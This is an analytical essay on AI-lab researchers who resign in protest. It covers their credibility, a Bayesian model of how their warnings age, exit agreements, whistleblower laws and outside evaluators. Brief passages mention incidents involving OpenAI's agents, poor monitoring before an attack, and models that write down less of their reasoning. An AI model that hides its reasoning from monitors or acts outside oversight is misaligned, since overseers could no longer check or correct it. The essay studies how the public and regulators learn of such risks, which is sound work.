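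Reporters still introduce him by his old job. Gioino's account of the hearing first calls him a former OpenAI researcher and only later the head of the AI Futures Project, the group behind his forecasts. The description will always be true, so it can lead listeners to assume he has current knowledge, which he does not claim. OpenAI could not refute his forecasts by calling him out of date. Critics need to show that he has misread the public evidence or that predictions he gave dates for have failed. They should take the predictions one at a time, because a detailed story can be convincing even when its steps are unlikely to all happen as described.

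Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, never relied much on what he had seen inside Google. When he left in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he had once thought general AI was decades away and no longer did. He also said publicly that he wanted to discuss the dangers without considering the effect on Google, and that the company had acted very responsibly. He did not leave over Google's conduct, so his was not a protest exit in the sense used here.

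Hinton's scientific reputation came from decades of research, much of it done before he joined Google. It grew after he left, when he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. By then he had been away for well over a year, and his knowledge of Google's unreleased models must have been almost useless, but more people had heard of him. Lichtenberg points out that Hinton's 2023 warning had to succeed on its own merits, without the public anger over data centres that helped Coxon.

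Expertise like Hinton's still doesn't settle the question. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks fears of human extinction are badly overblown. A listener choosing between them has to compare their arguments, and neither man's former employer matters much for that.

### The people nobody remembers

All eight people in the table are there because reporters wrote about them, so their careers can't show what usually happens to someone who leaves in protest. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, gave notice at OpenAI in May 2024, hours before she learned that Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, were leaving. She later posted a list of things OpenAI needed to improve, including how it made decisions, documented its work and enforced its policies. Her list was more specific than much of what Coxon wrote,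 but far fewer people remember it. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, left later that year and told colleagues that changes at the company had unsettled her.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 people publicly criticised a lab when they left in 2024 and that reporters still quote three of them. Someone who studied only those three would find that they had all kept an audience, although the other 57 had lost theirs. That person might also conclude that forecasting or a famous prize protects a critic's standing, but some of the 57 may have published forecasts too and still lost their audience.

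People who left without giving a reason are even harder to find. A fair study would start with everyone who worked on safety at a lab on a given date, perhaps using the author lists of its papers, and follow all those who left. It would record whether anyone consulted them a year later and, if so, whether those people wanted to know what they had seen or only what they thought.

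## A worked comparison of leaving and staying over time

A small model can roughly estimate how fast a former researcher's warning loses value and when a colleague who stayed becomes the better source. In the model, two researchers at the same lab conclude that it is unsafe. One resigns and says so publicly on her last day. The other stays, and the public may or may not find out what he thinks. A senator with no view either way wants to know whether the lab is unsafe now.

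Every input in the table is an assumption.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Senator's starting belief that the lab is unsafe | 50% |
| Chance that an insider says "unsafe" if it is | 80% |
| Chance that an insider says "unsafe" if it is not | 20% |
| Half-life of a claim about an unreleased model | 4 months |
| Half-life of a claim about the company's incentives | 36 months |
| Chance that the leaver would say "unsafe" whatever she had seen | None at first, then 30% |
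| Chance that the stayer's current view becomes public | 25% |

With these inputs, a fresh warning has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the senator's probability from 50% to 80%. ENFSI (2024), the European network of forensic science institutes, suggests a scale for forensic reports that rates a ratio between 2 and 10 as "weak support". It also says experts should base their probabilities on data or documented experience, and check how much the ratio changes when they vary them. The probabilities here have no such basis, so checking how the ratio changes matters more than any single result.

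### How the leaver's warning ages

As before, the chance that the lab has not changed t months after she leaves is p = 2^(−t/h), where h is the half-life in months. In the model, a lab that has changed is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

If a lab is unsafe today, there is a probability p that it is still in the state she saw, in which case she had an 80% chance of calling it unsafe. Otherwise a coin toss has reset the lab's state. The state she saw was then equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so the chance that she said "unsafe" is the average of 80% and 20%, which is 50%. Her overall chance of saying "unsafe" is therefore 0.8p + 0.5(1 − p), or 0.5 + 0.3p. The same steps for a lab that is safe today give 0.5 − 0.3p, so the ratio is (0.5 + 0.3p) / (0.5 − 0.3p).

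Her first claim is that the lab's newest unreleased model is unsafe. After 12 months, p is 0.125 and the ratio is about 1.16, so a senator who started at 50% should give the claim a probability of about 54%. Her second claim is that the company rewards managers for launching on time regardless of the danger. For this claim, also after 12 months, p is 0.79 and the ratio is about 2.8, so the senator should give it a probability of 74%.

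The senator may also suspect that she would have said "unsafe" whatever she had seen. If there is a 30% chance of that, she would give a fresh warning about an unsafe lab 86% of the time (30% plus 80% of the other 70%) and about a safe lab 44% of the time. The ratio on day one drops from 4 to about 1.95. It falls because false alarms more than double, from 20% to 44%, while true alarms rise only from 80% to 86%. Even a 10% suspicion would reduce the ratio to 2.9.

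| Months since leaving | Unreleased model | Same, with suspicion | Incentives | Same, with suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.95 | 4 | 1.95 |
| 6 | 1.54 | 1.26 | 3.3 | 1.81 |
| 12 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 2.8 | 1.69 |
| 24 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 2.2 | 1.51 |

For the claim about incentives, a 30% suspicion on the first day costs her more than two years of ageing would.

Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic shows how hard it is to choose the suspicion figure. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation because he had left before his shares vested. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* contrasts him with researchers, especially at Google, who had typically quit after years in the job and with their shares already vested. That is a reason to suspect him less of speaking for money, but the suspicion in the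 model covers more than financial motives. Someone who was sure before joining that every lab is reckless would sincerely say so whatever they saw inside, and giving up shares doesn't rule out that possibility.

In the model, suspicion can only weaken a warning, but it can also make a warning backfire. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) considers scenarios in which negative information about a candidate strengthens a rational voter's good opinion of him. Similarly, a senator might expect a leaver who is a determined critic to tell the worst story she has. If she tells only a vague one, he could reasonably conclude that there was nothing worse to find.

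### When the stayer overtakes her

The stayer's knowledge is always current, but the public probably won't hear it. The model compares a warning that is certain to come but is getting older with a current one that may never come. It does this by averaging the logarithm of the ratio. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so the logarithms of their ratios add.

Alan Turing used this kind of average during the Second World War to judge in advance how much a codebreaking procedure would yield. Good (1979), who was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, explains in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* that Turing measured evidence in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 10 is 10 decibans, and a ratio of 4 is about 6. Good thought that a deciban, or perhaps half of one, was about the smallest change in evidence that people can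 feel.

If silence from the stayer counts as no evidence, the stayer's 25% chance of providing 6 decibans averages 1.5, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.41. The leaver's claim falls below 1.5 decibans after about 1.8 half-lives, which is 7 months for the unreleased model and 65 months for the incentives. If the senator has the 30% suspicion of the leaver but none of the stayer, it takes about 0.9 half-lives, or 4 and 33 months. Averaging the senator's final belief instead of the logarithm gives similar answers. With that method and no suspicion, the break-even is exactly two half-lives, or 8 and 72 months.

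By twelve months, the weight of the leaver's claim about the model has fallen to 0.65 decibans, or 0.35 after allowing for suspicion. Good estimated that one deciban is about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that a person can notice, so the senator might not notice the claim's effect on his opinion.

The chance that the stayer's view becomes public matters about as much as the half-life.

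| Chance the stayer is heard | Unreleased model | Same, with suspicion | Incentives | Same, with suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 months | 9 months | 112 months | 80 months |
| 25% | 7 months | 4 months | 65 months | 33 months |
| 50% | 3 months | At once | 31 months | At once |

If the stayer has a 50% chance of being heard, a leaver under suspicion is behind from the day she resigns. All the other figures include a half-life, but claims about past events have none. If the leaver says the lab skipped a test in March, her ratio stays at 4, or at 1.95 if she is under suspicion, and a stayer with a 25% chance of being heard never overtakes her.

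### Shares, silence and numbers

A stayer who owns shares may keep his worries to himself. If that reduces the chance of the public hearing them from 25% to 15%, his average falls to 0.9 decibans and the leaver stays ahead for 10 months on the model and 91 on the incentives. But listeners should take more notice when he does speak. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers 1998) applies a model by the political scientist Randall Calvert to foreign policy and argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. If a shareholder speaks only when the evidence is strong, so that his warning has a ratio of 10, his average returns to 1.5 decibans (15% of 10).

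That depends on why he is usually quiet. Suppose the shares made him say "safe" 40% of the time whatever he saw. His warnings would become rarer by the same proportion at unsafe and safe labs, so the ratio between the two rates would still be 4, but his reassurances would be weaker evidence that a lab is safe.

Treating a stayer's silence as no evidence is right only if a stayer who thinks the lab is safe is as likely to stay quiet as one who thinks it is unsafe. *Calibrate Your Ad Response*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, applies the general rule to car advertisements: if seeing one makes you think better of the car, not seeing one should make you think a little worse of it.

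For the stayer, suppose only worried staff speak out, and a quarter of them do. The public hears a warning 20% of the time from an unsafe lab and 5% of the time from a safe one. Silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 80 to 95, which should lower the senator's belief that the lab is unsafe from 50% to about 46%. A worried stayer usually says nothing, so most of the time he slightly misleads the senator. His average drops to 0.95 decibans, and the leaver stays ahead for 10 and 89 months.

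At a more tolerant company, where 80% of worried staff speak up, silence should lower the senator's estimate to 30%. But few worried staff stay silent and mislead him, and the leaver is ahead for only 2 months on the model and 16 months on the incentives.

Three independent witnesses who leave and agree, each with a ratio of 4, would have a combined ratio of 64 on the day they left. If each of the other two had an even chance of simply repeating the first, the figure would be 9. A change at the lab makes all three out of date together. After 12 months, three independent leavers who resigned on the same day have a combined ratio of 1.28 on the unreleased model, against 1.16 for one of them alone. A thousand leavers could not raise it above 1.29, and neither could a single witness who was never wrong, because the remaining doubt is about what the lab has done since they left. So the senator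 would learn more about fast-changing matters from one person who left last month than from any number who left a year ago. On incentives, which change more slowly, the three still have a combined ratio of 7.7.

With managers, by contrast, a stayer whose memo has a 90% chance of reaching the person who decides averages 5.4 decibans. The leaver falls behind after two weeks on questions about the model and after four months on questions about the incentives. If the managers suspect the leaver, she starts behind, though they may suspect the stayer too.

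### Where the model is weakest

The least realistic assumption is the coin toss. Capabilities seldom fall, so a warning about them should stay accurate longer than the model assumes. But a company is especially likely to fix a weakness that a critic has just described on television, so her warning about it should go out of date sooner. The half-lives could also be wrong by a factor of two, which would put the first break-even between about 4 and 14 months, and the estimate of seven months is incomplete without that range. Raising insiders' accuracy from 80% to 90% makes less difference, moving the break-evens to 6 and 57 months.

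One person's departure can also prompt another to speak, which the model misses because it treats leaving and staying as competing options. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Evan Hubinger was replying to Coxon's announcement when he said that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger might have said so anyway. But if a resignation raises one colleague's chance of being heard from 25% to 50%, it adds an average of 1.5 decibans of current evidence, doubling that colleague's expected contribution. The leaver should get some credit for this even after her own knowledge is out of date.

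In the model, listening to both never hurts the senator, but it might if witnesses adjust what they say to who else is in the room. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a leader who can consult an adviser who shares her aims but knows less, a better-informed adviser with a stronger bias, or both. As the better-informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do best to drop the less-informed one, because that keeps the better-informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, she replaces the better-informed adviser instead. A leaver and a stayer with shares don't match these two advisers exactly, but the stayer may be less candid in a joint hearing with the leaver than in a private interview.

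These figures measure how much a yes-or-no claim changes one listener's belief. They leave out whether he acts on it and any detail that would help him act, so they don't show whether a researcher should resign. People also resign to avoid complicity, as officials do in Cameron and de Figueiredo's model, and that can be a good reason even if the resignation informs nobody.

### Objecting first

A researcher who delays resigning can check again. Suppose she repeats her check in three months and resigns only if she reaches the same conclusion. The chance that both checks worry her is 64% if the lab is unsafe and 4% if it is safe, so her warning would be 16 times as likely if the lab is unsafe, compared with 4 times after a single check. This assumes the two checks are independent and the lab hasn't changed between them, and she can only repeat the check while she still has access to the lab's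 systems.

Being able to leave can also make a researcher's objections more informative. Shimizu (2016), in *Cheap Talk with an Exit Option*, adds the option to resign to a standard model of advice. In the standard model, applied to a lab, a researcher knows how dangerous a project is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and her manager does not. She can send him any message without penalty, and he then chooses how cautiously to respond. At every level of danger, she prefers a response that is more cautious than the one he prefers by a fixed amount, b. He knows this gives her a reason to exaggerate, so he can't take her number literally. If b is 0.1, the most she can credibly tell him is which of two ranges the danger falls in. If b is 0.25 or more, she can't credibly tell him anything.

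Now suppose she can resign after seeing his response. If leaving would suit her almost as well as the best outcome she could get by staying, and her departure would hurt him badly, he will respond nearly as she wants so that she stays. She then has no reason to exaggerate the danger, because doing so would get her more caution than even she thinks is right. In the extreme case, she tells him exactly what she knows and never has to resign.

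The result holds only if the manager would mind losing her. A researcher with rare skills and two other offers is well placed to be believed, but readiness to leave doesn't lend credibility to someone the company would be relieved to see go. To get the information, the manager also has to do what she wants, which he may regret if her judgement is poor.

Levit (2017), in *Soft Shareholder Activism*, reaches a similar result for investors who can persuade a company but not force it. The option to sell their shares or launch a public campaign makes their private talks with the company more effective, while communicating in public is likely to be ineffective. But these investors want to change what the company does, and a public warning that doesn't persuade its managers can still be useful to a senator.

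Waiting also has risks, since the company may dismiss her or the warning may come too late. More invented figures show how these risks compare with the gains. If she resigns today under a 30% suspicion, her warning is worth 2.9 decibans. If she instead writes a memo, gives her managers three months, and then resigns, the dated memo shows that she objected before any quarrel, so suspicion falls to 10% and her warning is worth 4.7 decibans. But there is a 10% chance that the company fires her first, which leaves suspicion at 30%, and a 15% chance that the decision she hoped to influence has already been made, which makes the warning worth nothing. Her average is 3.8 decibans, so waiting is better, even before counting the second check or anything the managers learn from the memo.

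This holds only if the memo lowers the senator's suspicion. If he thinks she made up her mind years ago, the fact that she wrote it down won't reassure him. If his suspicion stays at 30%, waiting reduces her average from 2.9 to 2.5.

If the memo works and the risk of dismissal is 10%, waiting is worthwhile only while the chance of being too late is below about 34%. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that on some of the most aggressive scenarios, which he thought the industry was on course for, things could already be out of control by the end of 2027, according to reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. The end of 2027 was about 16 months after he resigned. If the last useful moment for a warning were equally likely to fall at any point in those 16 months, a three-month wait would have a 19% chance of missing it, and a six-month wait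 38%. Someone who shared his timetable could therefore reasonably object internally for three months but probably not for six, and the longer wait would also give the company more time to fire her.

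## Ways to keep information and credibility after leaving

A researcher who resigns can lose her records, her listeners' trust and her access to current work, and an exit contract can also take away her freedom to speak. No single measure restores all of these. Under a fairer contract she can criticise the company, but she still can't see next year's models. An evaluator working inside the lab can see them, but the company usually decides whom to let in.

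### OpenAI's exit agreement

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Willison quotes her as saying that even acknowledging the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

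Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign when he resigned that April. His equity was worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), and *OpenAI Exodus* puts it at 85% of his family's net worth. In a statement reprinted in *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, Kokotajlo said OpenAI had made clear that he would lose the equity in 60 days if he did not sign. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak later was more important.

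OpenAI backed down after Piper's report. Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. The company then sent former employees a memo saying that they would keep their equity whether or not they had signed, and that it would not enforce the ban on criticism. Those who had signed still had to trust OpenAI not to enforce the ban later because, as thezvi pointed out, saying that you do not intend to enforce an agreement is weaker than revoking it.

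Kokotajlo apparently did not have to give up the money. His refusal is still good evidence of sincerity, because when he refused, he expected to lose it.

That kind of evidence answers doubts about a leaver's motives but not about whether her information is still current. In the model of the senator, a 30% suspicion that she would have called the lab unsafe anyway limits his belief to 66% on the day she resigns. If giving up her equity removed that suspicion entirely, his belief would rise to 80%. A year later, removing it would raise his belief in her claim about the unreleased model only from 52% to 54%, but would still raise his belief in her claim about the company's incentives from 63% to 74%.

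Although Kokotajlo refused to sign, *OpenAI Exodus* notes that he was still bound by a confidentiality agreement. He could say he had lost confidence in OpenAI, but he risked a lawsuit if he used internal documents to show why.

The exit agreement also made it hard to interpret other people's silence. William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI more capable than people, resigned in February 2024 and announced it without giving a reason. When asked why, he answered "no comment". He might have signed an agreement he couldn't mention, or he might have wanted privacy. Silence is easier to interpret once a company drops such terms.

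### The four requests of "Right to Warn"

In June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that asked AI companies for four commitments. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or withhold vested equity to punish it. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They would let current and former employees raise concerns in public, provided trade secrets were protected. They would also not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that employees should try an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists.

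Under the first request, Kokotajlo would not have had to make his choice. Only the last request would let a former employee publish confidential evidence for a specific charge, and it drew the strongest objection. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, said it would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they judged it right, which can be dangerous even when they mean well. He also thought it would upset an unwritten bargain in which lab leaders let their staff voice worries about AI in public as long as nobody shares confidential information.

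Achiam is right that a researcher can misjudge which technical details are safe to publish. But his bargain allows general warnings, which outsiders can mostly make for themselves, and forbids the specific evidence that only insiders have. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders distinguishes trade secrets, which another organisation could use to copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions or facts about safety measures, which may give a competitor no advantage. This partly answers Achiam's objection, because a former employee could reveal that the lab skipped a test without describing how the model works. The distinction is less useful when the danger lies in the design, as in Mikita Balesni's worry about models that write down less of their reasoning.

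All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The only current employee of any lab to give his name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who said he had nothing to warn about at his present or former employers. His signature therefore shows that someone without a grievance wanted the protections, but it is not evidence of wrongdoing at a lab.

### Whom the law protects

The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were legal. Newer laws and bills fill part of that gap, but they differ in how they treat people who have already left.

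| Law | Former employees | What a person may report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not mentioned | Violations of the law, and some catastrophic dangers | The state attorney general, federal authorities, certain people at the company | In force since January 2026 |
| EU whistleblower directive | Protected | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company, the authorities and sometimes the public | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 |
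| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protected | Violations of federal law, security weaknesses, and some dangers to the public | The company, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Still a bill in November 2026 |

SB 53 gives its widest protection to "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger that results from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that courts could read "covered employee" broadly enough to include anyone working on information security, or narrowly enough to include only a few safety staff.

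A risk counts as catastrophic only if it threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack were worried about conduct of a kind the definition covers. But to use this protection, they would have needed reasonable cause to expect harm on that scale.

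Any employee in California may report a violation of the law to the government. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. LawAI points out that staff can therefore now tell the authorities when their company's published account of its safety measures is false. The public may learn nothing unless the attorney general acts on the report.

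The section's text, as reproduced by FindLaw, does not mention former employees. Someone fired for a report she made while employed has a clear claim, but someone who first reports after leaving is in a weaker position. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the removal of contractors from the protections among the changes to the bill. The section also does not list journalists or outside groups such as METR as recipients of reports, so it would not protect a researcher merely for talking to them.

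If an employee sues, she only has to show that her report contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. That rule could help in a dispute like one that Sayidali and colleagues describe. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. But a danger to children using a product probably isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so the executive might have to show that she had reported a violation of the law. The state can also fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, although an employee who wins her case can get damages too.

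The 2019 European directive comes closer to protecting people who leave in protest. It covers people whose job has ended and, as LawAI notes, members of their families, which matters when both partners work in AI. It can also protect someone who goes public, if the authorities failed to act on her report in time or she had reasonable grounds to expect an imminent danger to the public. But it protects only people who report a breach of law. It also applies through the national laws of EU countries, so it would be of little use to most researchers in San Francisco.

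The proposed American law would cover former employees and contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported on 5 November that it was still pending. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. The bill has sponsors from both parties, so a new version could still do well.

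Even if it passes, the bill may do less for people who have left than for those who stay. Its remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, which suit someone the company has just fired. A researcher who resigned is more likely to worry about losing her shares or being sued. The bill would address part of that worry by stopping a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who has made a protected report. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to protect equity explicitly and to forbid agreements that discourage reports. They also want it to protect public disclosures when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent and serious.

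Gitau and colleagues also object to a phrase that protects reports of a danger only where the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it. A lab that had set up a hotline or a new committee after a complaint could argue that it had responded, and that the employee had no protection. Gitau and colleagues campaign for whistleblowers and so want broad rules, but the weakness looks real because the company's response is often what the employee is complaining about.

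Congress might also replace part of California's law. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would move the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, according to a sponsor's office quoted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If SB 53's duties disappeared, employees could no longer report breaches of them and would have to rely on whatever protection the new federal law offered.

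New York City's council was still examining at its October hearing whether to pay whistleblowers a share of the fines when AI companies break the law, The Indian Express reports. The federal bill offers no such reward. A reward could replace some of the income a researcher loses by speaking, but the company would call her a paid accuser. That charge would be weaker than it is against someone who writes a memoir, because she would get nothing unless the city found a violation and fined the company. Because the rewards would come only from fines, they would encourage people to report violations but not the lawful dangers that worried the "Right to Warn" signatories. They might also encourage people to wait until a violation is large enough to pay well.

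### Evidence made before departure

A dated memo can make up for lost records because it shows what a researcher knew and whom she told. It is most useful if she separates what she saw from what she inferred, and names the logs that would show whether anyone has fixed the problem. But the memo normally stays on the company's computers when she leaves, and taking a copy may break her contract. Facebook's executives made that complaint about the documents Frances Haugen took.

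Leopold Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI shows why such records matter. According to thezvi's summary of his account, he wrote a memo about the risk of foreign spies stealing the company's models and methods, and sent it to the board after a serious security incident. HR gave him an official warning for doing so. When OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was why he was being fired instead of warned again. The main official charge was that he had leaked information in a document he shared with outside researchers. He says he removed the confidential parts first.

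This is only Aschenbrenner's side, and OpenAI had not responded to it when thezvi wrote more than a week later. He turned down nearly a million dollars in equity rather than sign the exit papers, which makes him more believable but does not show why the company fired him. Dated copies of the memo, the warning and the notes of the dismissal meeting would let an outsider check much of his story, but not whether OpenAI's security is any better today.

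A lawful report to a regulator creates a dated account that the company doesn't control. SB 53 also creates an internal record by requiring large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Directors would then find it hard to claim they had not been told, even after the employee had left. An anonymous report does less for the employee's credibility unless she can prove she wrote it. A report may also lead to no action because, according to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no legal violation.

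A departing researcher can also leave a sealed, dated statement with her lawyer, to be opened if the company later denies what happened. The lawyer should be ready to confirm that there was only one, since she could have written several contradictory statements and opened only the one that came true.

A colleague who still has access can confirm that a leaver's claim is still true, which a sealed statement cannot do. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks did something like this when they publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon. If the claim is a year old and concerns an unreleased model, nearly all its credibility comes from the colleague, who also takes nearly all the risk. A journalist can reduce that risk by speaking to several employees in confidence, but readers then have to trust the journalist.

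### Noisy withdrawal

Lawyers can signal trouble without describing it. A lawyer who finds that a client is using her work to commit fraud must stop acting for the client, but she still has a duty to keep the client's confidences. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, she may sometimes need to announce that she has withdrawn and disown an opinion or document she prepared. This is called a noisy withdrawal, and it lets anyone relying on the document know not to trust it.

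In 2002 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed requiring some lawyers who advise listed companies to do this. If a company failed to deal with serious wrongdoing, its outside lawyer would have had to resign, tell the Commission that she had done so for "professional considerations", and disown any filing tainted by the wrongdoing. Many lawyers objected that clients would stop confiding in them, and the Commission never adopted the proposal.

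A safety researcher could do the same with a test report if labs named the people responsible for each one they published. After resigning, she could state that she no longer stood behind a particular report. Her statement would be far more specific than Mrinank Sharma's letter about a world in peril, so a regulator would know which document to ask about. It would also stay useful for as long as anyone relied on that report.

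When a researcher disowns a report, how much listeners should infer depends on how rarely researchers disown sound ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers disown one in five misleading reports and one in a hundred sound ones. Disowning a report would then have a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of the report being misleading. If researchers began to disown reports over minor disagreements about wording, the ratio would fall sharply.

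The method also puts the company at a disadvantage, because it cannot rebut a charge that nobody has made, and outsiders may imagine the worst. The lawyers' objection applies to labs too. Managers might stop showing doubtful results to anyone who could disown the report, or ask more compliant people to sign. Requiring the company to publish every withdrawal with its own reply would be fairer to both sides than leaving the researcher to announce it alone.

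### Outside evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators can look at a company's current models and safeguards, which former employees cannot do. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let such evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord later that month. One of its four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, as Koch and his co-authors describe. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which implies that nobody can enforce it in court.

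The companies choose these evaluators and, under a voluntary arrangement, can decline to renew the contract of one whose findings they dislike. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, so its criticism deserves more weight than its praise.

The rules for financial auditors offer a partial remedy. A company listed in the United States pays its own auditor, but a committee of independent directors hires the auditor. If the auditor resigns or is dismissed, the company must announce this within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor. The auditor must then write a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. Labs could adopt the same rule for evaluators without waiting for a law, so that removing an inconvenient evaluator would alert the public to a possible problem.

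It would be better still if a regulator chose the evaluator, or at least had to approve its removal. The FRONTIER Act would make developers of frontier models submit to review by independent verification organisations. How independent those organisations are will depend largely on who appoints and pays them.

Evaluators also lack legal protection. Gitau and colleagues explain that someone at a testing organisation might discover that a lab had reported only its favourable results, or had designed a test to make a model look less capable. Because she is neither the lab's employee nor its contractor, the proposed federal law probably wouldn't cover her. SB 53 doesn't protect evaluators either.

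A similar gap left earlier whistleblowers unprotected. In 2002, Congress protected people who reported fraud at listed companies, but the Department of Labor dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress later widened the law to include subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covered contractors' employees. Gitau and colleagues want the AI bill to cover anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

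Outsiders can discover some problems without any access. Koch and his co-authors write that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about at least one incident involving its agents, until external investigators found it. But outsiders can do this only when a model does something visible outside the company, and by then the harm may already have happened.

If evaluators had wide access, legal protection and the freedom to publish, the public would depend less on resignations to learn about safeguards. Evaluators would still need employees to tell them which of thousands of logs to read. They would also struggle to learn what leaders say in private or why a critic missed a promotion, because companies tend to behave better when outsiders are present.

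Former employees could help evaluators more than they help the public, because evaluators can check whether old knowledge still holds. If a researcher who left a year ago lists ten weaknesses in a lab's safeguards, and such weaknesses have a half-life of eight months, only three or four are likely to remain. A senator couldn't tell which, but an evaluator with access could test all ten and publish the ones that still work. The list would be poor testimony, but it would give the evaluator very good leads if the researcher's confidentiality agreement lets her share it.

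### Help for insiders

Several organisations advise employees who are deciding whether to speak out, including Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative, which published Gitau and colleagues' analysis suggesting amendments to the federal bill. These groups can find an employee a lawyer before she resigns, explain which law covers her, and help her describe a danger without revealing a trade secret. That help makes it harder for the company to shift the argument from safety to a broken contract, but it cannot keep her knowledge current after she leaves.

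A support group can also compare accounts from people who don't know about each other, whereas colleagues who speak out together have usually talked beforehand. If two employees separately bring the same complaint, the group would have to avoid telling either one what the other said until both accounts were in writing. Otherwise the accounts would no longer be independent, and their agreement would be weaker evidence.

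Telling an outside group about confidential work may itself breach a contract. A lawyer is a safer first contact than a friend at a safety organisation, because the law usually keeps what clients tell their lawyers private. Support groups also have their own interests, since they campaign for stronger laws and a famous case helps the campaign. A good group will tell some callers that their evidence is too weak to publish. It could make its other cases more credible by reporting each year how many people asked for help and how many it advised not to go public.
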